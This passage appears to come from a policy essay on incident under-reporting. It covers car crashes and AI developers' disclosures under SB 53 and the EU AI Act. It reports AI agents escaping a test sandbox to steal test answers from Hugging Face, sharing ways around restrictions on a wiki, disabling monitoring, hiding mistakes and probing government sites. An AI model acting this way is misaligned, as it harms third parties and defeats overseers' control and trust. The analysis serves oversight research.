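Suppose Level 2 cars have 100 reportable crashes a month under the old criteria, 35 of them reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. Under the new criteria the count drops to 65, even if there are just as many crashes and every company reports honestly. The reporting rate, r, stays the same, but the true count, N, now covers a smaller set of events.

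The change can also make robotaxis look more at fault in the crashes that are still reported. A robotaxi company must still report damage below $1,000 if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Suppose robotaxis have 50 such minor crashes, and in 30 of them another car runs into the robotaxi. Those 30 disappear from the record, leaving 20 in which the robotaxi did the hitting. Without any change in driving, the robotaxis' apparent share of the blame rises from 40% to 100%.

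Analysts can make the older and newer data partly comparable by applying the new criteria to the older reports, which NHTSA keeps in an archive. They can't apply the old criteria to the newer data, because nobody has to report the excluded crashes any more. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, recalls speculation that the new administration would repeal the order rather than amend it. Consumer Reports (2025), a nonprofit that tests products, complained that the amendment dropped some reports and did not meaningfully address under-reporting.

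### Counting takeovers in California

California also tracked disengagements. Each year, companies that tested automated cars there had to report how often the technology failed or a test driver had to take over for safety. They also reported the miles driven, so journalists could rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

The companies themselves judged whether safety had required a takeover. Suppose test drivers at two companies each take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. One company reports all 100, or one per 1,000 miles. The other replays each takeover in a simulator, decides that 90 were unnecessary for safety, and reports ten, or one per 10,000 miles. The second company looks ten times better even though the cars are identical, and it may sincerely believe its simulator results. A company could also improve its ranking by testing on empty roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer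 before they intervene, which would be dangerous. Ranking companies by their reported rates acted as an event penalty, although no legislature had set one.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Besides collisions, companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Hard braking should be easier to compare between companies, because it can be measured from a vehicle's speed data and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the car would have done next. System failures are more open to interpretation.

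### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also struck her and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). Cruise told NHTSA about the crash but left the dragging out of its initial reports and, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024), out of a verbal summary.

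The robotaxi's cameras had recorded what happened. The California DMV said that Cruise had first shown it footage only up to when the car initially stopped, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended the company's permits to operate cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

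The federal penalties took much longer. In September 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, about the maximum fine for a single violation lasting 54 days at the current daily rate. Cruise also had to submit a plan for complying with the order, CarPro reported. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to Claims Journal (2024). The fine was part of a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which puts the charge on hold while the company meets certain conditions. A month later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, though it also cited the cost of expanding in a competitive market.

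Concealment almost certainly left Cruise worse off than disclosure would have. Either way, Cruise would have had to deal with the injured woman's claim, the fault in its software and the bad publicity. Concealment also brought $2 million in federal fines and whatever part of the suspension was due to the misrepresentation.

But if the concealment penalty, F, is only slightly higher than f, a company that weighs only costs will report only if it is almost sure it would be caught. Suppose disclosure would have cost $20 million. If discovery adds only the $2 million in fines, the company reports if it puts the chance of discovery above 91%. If a longer suspension adds another $100 million, the threshold falls to about 16%. The threat of a longer suspension was therefore probably a much stronger deterrent than the fines. It is impossible to say how much stronger, because the DMV also considered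 the cars unsafe and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day.

Discovery was also very likely, since the victim survived and a video existed. A company that weighed the risks rationally would have expected to gain little from silence. Cruise's behaviour fits better with Kaplow and Shavell's point that people sometimes misjudge the risk of being caught, or with employees who hoped to get through the next meeting.

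Cruise had reported the crash, so NHTSA's crash count, R, correctly included it. But the company had omitted the detail that made the crash unusually serious, so even a reporting rate of 100% would not have revealed the problem.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla submitted many of these reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

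NHTSA listed 123 suspect reports in a letter of 25 September, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The agency had also received allegations that Tesla knew of crashes from customers' claims and had not reported them, so it told the company to list every such crash. The list would have shown directly, though by Tesla's own account, how many of these crashes had gone unreported. On 10 October NHTSA sent a revised letter with the same reference number that dropped this request. It instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't confirm, and why the company had not reported a crash that killed four people and had been in the news. The agency also moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November.

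The inquiry was still open on 1 September 2026, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026). If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as one related series, the maximum fine would come to about $1.1 million per report. Tesla would reach that maximum once the reports averaged 41 days overdue, and further delay would not increase the fine.

A report filed long after a crash isn't necessarily overdue, because the deadline depends on when Tesla had notice of the crash. NHTSA raised the possibility that faulty communication modules in some cars had kept crash data from reaching the company. The same faults may also have left other crashes out of the record altogether, which would be more worrying. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data, and partly answered the question itself in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway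 Visibility Conditions* (2026), which concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, notes that Tesla had described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting.

That investigation also shows why delays in reporting matter. A fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it 212 days later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, the company began developing an update to the software that detects when glare or dust is impairing the cameras. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. If Tesla had recognised the fatal crash earlier, it could probably have started the repair earlier. However, the timing doesn't prove that the report prompted the repair, and the document doesn't give the date when Tesla first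 knew of the crash.

### Redacted reports and outside records

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was on a road where its system was designed to work, and the crash narrative. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its filings, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Since Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, most Level 2 crash narratives are hidden from the public. Tesla also redacts every crash description for its Austin robotaxis, which had at least 14 incidents in their first eight months (Electrek, 2026).

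Redaction doesn't reduce the number of reported crashes, and NHTSA still receives the full text. But it prevents victims, journalists and researchers from noticing an omission like Cruise's, because Cruise should have described the dragging in the narrative.

Lambert has been matching Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news, using the city, the type of car and the time of the crash. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported three more cases in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Sometimes the company's report contains more than the outside account. After a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, in May 2026, police suggested a medical emergency and mentioned neither driver assistance nor speed. According to OhMyGeek!, Tesla's report put the car at 104 mph with driver assistance engaged, though this doesn't show that the system caused the crash.

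This kind of matching can't measure under-reporting, because it starts from crashes that Tesla did report. To estimate the reporting rate, r, researchers would have to start from police, insurance or court records, as the injury studies did with compensation claims. The crash that killed four people is the sort of case they would look for, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. The outside records also have gaps, as the Clute crash shows. If the driver is dead and the police don't ask the manufacturer for data, the manufacturer may be the only party that knows the system was on.

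## Reports of incidents at AI developers

An incident caused by an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, is harder to recognise than a car crash. The agent may leave its test environment and read files it should not have seen without damaging anything, and often only its developer has the full logs. The laws that require reports of such events probably cover few of the incidents that became public in 2026.

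### What developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois's SB 315 defines a critical safety incident in the same way as the other two laws.

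Three of that definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from a single bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

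The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU nor the American rules require anyone to make the incident reports public.

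SB 53 fines developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. The event penalty, f, comes from lawsuits under other laws, from customers and from the press. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million in event penalties, and that being found out after not reporting it would cost $30 million plus the fine. If the fine is $1 million, a company that weighs only costs will report only if it thinks the chance of being found out is above about 97%. If the fine is $600 million, which is 3% of $20 billion in revenue, the threshold is about 5%. Both fines are maximums, and they apply only if the law required a report.

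The California deadline also runs from discovery. A developer that never searches its logs may have nothing to report and miss no deadline.

### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026).

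Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth category could apply, and they go through its conditions one by one:

- Deception of the developer. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every available means of solving the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did.
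- Outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. This condition is arguably met, since the test measured hacking skill in a controlled setting and its designers did not plan for an attack on a real company.
- A materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements, and a break-in with limited losses is a long way from mass casualties.

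GovAI noted that California officials thought it fell short. Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that the test is circular, because deciding whether agents were deceptive, or whether a risk has grown, often requires the information that a report is meant to provide. Even a mandatory report has to include little more than the date and a short summary.

The EU code might cover the attack more easily, because a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if no one dies. But lawyers could dispute that too, because the Act regulates models on the EU market and one of the two models involved had not been released.

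Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a later disclosure, in early October, in which OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks much closer to California's fourth category, which includes subverting a developer's monitoring, though whether it meets the condition about catastrophic risk could still be disputed.

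### Who noticed first

Because the laws required so little, most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary statements, victims and outside researchers.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When those affected learned of it | What led to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models reached real systems in four tests | From April | Anthropic | – | – | Anthropic's own statements, from 30 July |
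| OpenAI: intrusion at RubyGems, a software repository | 5 May to 18 June | – | – | – | A report by outsiders |
| OpenAI: agents used a German wiki as a message board | 24 May to 22 June | Perhaps the wiki's moderator | Weeks before September, perhaps in June | In June, when the moderator deleted pages | A Reuters story; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI: failed break-in at Data USA, a statistics site | 28 May | Outside researchers | – | – | The researchers' report, 23 September |
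| Probably OpenAI: failed break-in at the US Education Department | 17 June | Outside researchers | – | 25 September, from the researchers | The researchers' findings |
| OpenAI: access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | By 10 September | 10 September, from OpenAI | The Australian government's announcement, 23 September |
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face | After Hugging Face told it | By 16 July | Hugging Face's statement, 16 July; OpenAI's, 21 July |
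| Anthropic: 20 visa applications on a live government site | May and August | – | – | – | Anthropic's statement, October |

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. Google confirmed an incident after a press report.

The date of discovery is the most important column, because only that date can distinguish prompt reporting from concealment, but it is also the column with the most gaps. In the Australian case, a model that OpenAI was training gained access to public and non-public files on the Medicare portal. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* relays the government's statement that the portal contains statistics but no individual medical information, and that the main Medicare systems were unaffected. OpenAI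 told Services Australia, a government agency, 84 days after the event. It reported very quickly if it had found the episode in its logs the day before, but kept quiet for up to 12 weeks if it had known since June.

The evidence conflicts on when OpenAI learned of the German wiki incident. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts in which agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers' best guess is that OpenAI employees found out and that activity plummeted a day later, which would mean somebody at the company knew by June. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) says that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Both accounts could be right if engineers stopped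 the activity in June and senior officials heard of it later.

OpenAI explained that the wiki activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The explanation may have been sincere, but this reasoning kept the episode out of the count. A second wiki takeover is less newsworthy than the first, but a regulator needs reports of both to know how often such episodes happen.

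Four anonymous sources described resistance inside OpenAI to widening the internal review, some of it from legal advisers, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters investigation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that OpenAI said it was false that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. No public documents support either account.

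### What outsiders can find

Agents that use the public internet can leave traces on websites their developer does not control. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that checks web addresses for threats, and found that agents had been using it to get around limits on their internet access. The research lab Transluce published the dataset, which contains tens of thousands of queries from November 2025 to September 2026.

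Cable and colleagues found three attempts by AI agents to break into public data providers: a digital library at the University of New Mexico, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None appears to have succeeded. The agents were doing ordinary data retrieval, not security tests, and turned to hacking when normal requests failed. Cable and colleagues link the second and third attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They also found similar activity from at least 6 March, about two months before the earliest previously public incident, and weaker evidence from November.

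A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department site on a single day in June, including one crude and unsuccessful break-in attempt. They told the department 100 days after the event, and the department said it had seen no impact on its services. OpenAI said it was still investigating.

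This is the closest thing to an independent measure of agent incidents, but it has large gaps. It excludes scans that users marked as private. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), a 48-hour investigation of the same activity, found that some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so public data alone cannot rule out access to sensitive information.

Some developers are also much easier to identify from the traces than others. About half of the usernames on the German wiki appeared to refer to OpenAI, and more than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai". If another company's agents had done the same things under neutral names, researchers would have found the traffic but not known whose it was. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute similar attempts at Canada's national archive to anyone, and Gulf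 News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports that Transluce could not determine who was behind suspicious activity at several US agencies. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists agents built on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get around website restrictions, so the behaviour isn't confined to OpenAI. OpenAI may dominate the table partly because its agents were easy to recognise.

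These discoveries do not give a reliable reporting rate, r, because researchers look for undisclosed cases and would not have counted an incident that OpenAI had already published. OpenAI does not seem to have published any of the wiki, RubyGems, Data USA or Education Department cases before outsiders did, so these cases alone would suggest a rate of zero. A proper estimate would compare the researchers' full list with OpenAI's internal list, as in capture–recapture, but OpenAI's list is not public.

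### Developers that published anyway

Several AI developers have disclosed incidents even though the simple economic model predicts that companies with a high event penalty and a low chance of discovery stay silent. After OpenAI's statement of 21 July, other developers searched their own logs. Anthropic published its first three cases nine days later, according to Anadolu Agency, and added a fourth in September. It volunteered that a malicious software package published by its model had ended up on 15 computers, an embarrassing disclosure for a safety-minded company.

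OpenAI also began to publish more. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected behaviour. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives target times of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed time. They probably include the most serious incidents, since those are the most likely to involve outside victims and lawyers.

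OpenAI also volunteered cases involving US government sites. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that an agent used login details it found online to retrieve Census Bureau data that were already public, and that other agents accessed public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission in ways OpenAI had not intended.

Part of this openness fits the reporting condition, f < p × F. After the Hugging Face break-in, journalists and researchers were looking for similar events, so the probability of detection, p, had risen. The penalty for concealment, F, had probably risen too, because a company caught hiding an incident that autumn would have faced a hostile Congress and press. The penalty for reporting, f, may fall when several companies disclose incidents together, because none of them stands out.

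Fear of discovery can't fully explain the six reports, however. Some described models that hid mistakes from users and inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding most of these incidents. The least discoverable cases also seem to have been fairly harmless, like the minor violations that firms disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy. The earliest of these cases dated from October 2025 and was reported about 11 months later.

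A company's disclosures would be much stronger evidence of openness if they included a serious incident that nobody else could have found. The Australian case comes close, since OpenAI told the government about it 13 days before the public heard. But by then the wiki story was already public, and outsiders were searching for more traces of the same agents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over cyberattacks by AI models. It was the first suit by a state over the attacks, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. Bonta's office had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena.

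The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outsiders had found.

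The attorney general accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of these events. The complaint says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also pointed to its technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organisations. The same article notes that no court has tested the allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims it has yet to prove.

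The figure of 80 is ambiguous. The complaint refers to losses of control, while Bonta, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office also wrote of "cyber incidents". These may not be the same thing, since an agent that uploads a file without permission is arguably out of control, but few people would call that a cyberattack. Without a definition, there could be 80 separate episodes or far fewer, with several agents in each.

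The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information. If this refers to the Australian portal, the complaint's account sounds much worse than the Australian government's.

What other companies learn from the suit depends on whether it punishes disclosure, conduct or silence. On paper, it is mostly about conduct. The complaint's cover page cites two statutes, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, and does not cite SB 53. The main event, the attack on Hugging Face, became public because Hugging Face announced it, so OpenAI could not have avoided that part of the suit by keeping quiet.

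The state also uses the missing details to argue that the true extent of the problem is unknown. But it uses OpenAI's disclosures against the company too. NPR notes that the allegations draw partly on OpenAI's own publications, and the Associated Press says the complaint cites OpenAI's October report about disabled monitoring and a later research paper. OpenAI also provided the most quoted figure in the case, in response to an investigation.

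A lawyer at another developer could conclude that the company should answer the regulator fully, because OpenAI's alleged stonewalling gave the state an extra grievance. The lawyer could also conclude that the company should avoid counting its losses of control, so that it has no total to disclose. The complaint partly discourages this second approach by treating poor monitoring as misconduct in its own right. If the courts accept that argument, developers will also face a penalty for failing to look for such incidents, which SB 53's deadline does not impose.

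Anthropic also disclosed that its models had entered outside systems, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. So far he has sued only OpenAI. This is some evidence that disclosure alone does not bring a lawsuit, but OpenAI's incidents were also larger and more numerous, as far as the public knows. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

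It is too early to tell whether the suit has reduced voluntary reporting. A decline could also result from the safeguards that OpenAI has strengthened, or from chance, because the counts are small. If a batch of six reports were followed by a batch of one, chance alone could produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

### From an event to a database entry

An incident appears in a public database only after several steps. The developer has to monitor the run in which it happens, and the monitoring has to flag it. An employee has to recognise it as an incident and pass it on. The company then has to decide that a law requires a report or that it wants to publish one. If a regulator keeps the report confidential, the database can include the incident only if a journalist or the company makes it public.

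Penalties for events mainly affect the middle of this chain, where people decide what to call an event and whom to tell. Changes at the start can matter more. Suppose a developer's agents cause 400 events one year and 200 the next, while the company extends its monitoring from 10% of runs to 50%:

| | First year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 400 | 200 |
| In monitored runs, and flagged | 40 | 100 |
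| Classified as incidents (half) | 20 | 50 |
| Published (one in five) | 4 | 10 |

In this example, the number of events halves and published reports rise by 150%, so the overall reporting rate, r, rises from 1% to 5%, even though staff are equally honest in both years.

Monitoring at OpenAI seems to have been incomplete. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim days later, and had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had left their test environment. Some of the growth in reported incidents during 2026, and probably a good deal of it, must therefore come from companies monitoring more closely.

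The last filter on reports is the step from publication to a database. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, striking events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) adds that a report can take months to appear in such a database.

To avoid relying on news reports, one study collected conversations with AI systems that users had shared on the social network X. From more than 183,420 of these transcripts, it identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system covertly pursued a goal its user did not intend, or showed related behaviour. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold, which suggests that growing interest was not the whole explanation. But people were probably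 also using more agents and giving them longer tasks, so the rate per task may have risen much less. Some users share screenshots, which are easy to fake. The method also misses incidents in developers' own tests, where the most serious known incidents of 2026 took place.

### Ten of 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced a count that avoids most of these filters. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe its late July 2026 evaluation of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 actions that it had not authorized. In one case, agents invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

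This count can be converted to a rate because the institute knew how many runs it had carried out, including the 112 in which it found nothing wrong. The institute also did not build the models. About 8% of runs contained an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. Counting actions instead would give 16 per 100 runs, but this is a poorer measure of how often a run goes wrong because the actions were clustered, with nearly two per affected run.

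At a rate of 8%, a developer would reach 80 affected runs after about 1,000 runs. The Hugging Face episode alone involved roughly 1,200 agents, and large developers presumably run far more tests than that in a year. OpenAI's alleged 80 losses of control could therefore be surprisingly low, perhaps because its monitoring missed many or it counts only serious cases. Alternatively, the two figures may measure different things. The institute left internet access open, while OpenAI's agents often had to get past a restriction first, and an unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a loss of control.

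The institute's figure can't be applied directly to other tests, because agents with different tasks or tighter restrictions will behave differently. The sample is also too small to track progress closely. If the same evaluation found four affected runs out of 122 the following year, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the two years about one time in six. Several hundred runs a year under fixed conditions would be much more informative, and a developer's legal exposure would not affect the count.

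Few, if any, of these 19 actions would have reached a regulator under SB 53. The law places the duty to report on developers, apparently nobody was injured, and the one deception described targeted a stranger's software project rather than the model's developer.

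## Capability findings that trigger costly safeguards

Unlike an incident, a capability finding exists only if somebody tests the model and draws a conclusion. That conclusion depends on how hard the evaluators try, how they score the attempts and where the developer has set the threshold. The true count, N, is therefore harder to define than for crashes or dead turtles. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on one attempt in 20. It has a 5% chance of succeeding if evaluators let it try once, and a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if they let it try 50 times. Both figures are accurate, so a developer that runs its own tests has some choice over the result.

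### What crossing a threshold costs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by a model and for automated research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe what the company commits to at each.

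| Finding | What the developer's policy requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology and chemistry | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: High in cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Strong security |
| OpenAI: Critical in any field | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
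| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | At least the protections Anthropic already has |
| Anthropic: high-stakes sabotage | An account of the model's capabilities and of how Anthropic monitors it |
| Anthropic: automated research | Work towards the relevant goals in Anthropic's own safety roadmap |

The first Critical finding delayed some of OpenAI's training by weeks rather than years, though a Critical finding looks by far the most burdensome. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it was. The company had paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The same post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with access to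 the model's most advanced hacking skills limited at first to a small group of testers.

Not all of this delay counts as a penalty for the finding, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as a second reason for slowing down. Some costs continue after the delay ends. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the most capable training runs. For a run with $500 million in computing costs, that would be about $100 million more.

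The requirements may also change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are reaching thresholds it mostly drew up in 2023. By November the company required one safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that such requirements slow releases and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back.

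### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy used to resemble OpenAI's more closely. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the company did not have the matching safeguards. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that commitment. The company argued that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. It now recommends the most demanding safeguards, such as security that could keep out state-backed thieves, for the whole industry, and will adopt them only if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.4, in force since July, has the same main parts.

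Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people thought. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

Anthropic also argued that it had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability level, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. Regulated parties seldom admit to such an incentive. The admission doesn't show that Anthropic ever suppressed a finding, and it also helped justify a change that the company wanted for competitive reasons.

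Under the reporting condition, f < p × F, a lower event penalty should make Anthropic's findings more candid. But a finding provides little protection if it triggers few safeguards. Anthropic now partly compensates for this by publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers unreleased models if they add significant risk. Anthropic decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic judges the redactions significant. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not have kept.

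Developers also slow down even when no threshold requires it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and said no safety incident prompted the decision. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. A finding is less of a burden to a company that would have delayed anyway.

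### No test, or a late one

A developer that expects a costly result can gain by not testing, as the testing condition in the economic models showed. OpenAI's framework covers any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, decides doubtful cases. A smaller version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no further safety measures. These rules reasonably save effort, but they rely on forecasting a result that nobody has measured.

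Developers also stop looking for capabilities they no longer track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics without thresholds. It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Anthropic removed radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from its policy in February 2026 without giving a reason. Both companies may be right about the risks, but a model that becomes dangerous in one of these fields no longer crosses any threshold.

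Late testing is a less obvious way to delay costly safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires evaluations before deployment, and earlier ones only if the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. Suppose a model learns to break into well-defended networks in March, employees start using it in April, and evaluators test it in July before an August release. The finding is accurate and the safeguards are ready before customers get the model, but employees have already used it for three months without them.

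The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this is a real possibility. One of the two models involved was unreleased. Fortune (2026) reported that month that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw and carried out an attack that nobody asked for, which resembles part of the Critical definition. The definition also requires a "hardened target", and it is debatable whether Hugging Face was one. However, the first model OpenAI classified as Critical was Astra, on 1 September, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

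### How hard the evaluators try

OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and in a version that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Skipping any of these can lower the score. If a model could solve 60% of the tasks but refuses half of those, evaluators who test the ordinary version will record 30%, even though an attacker who gets around the refusals would get 60%.

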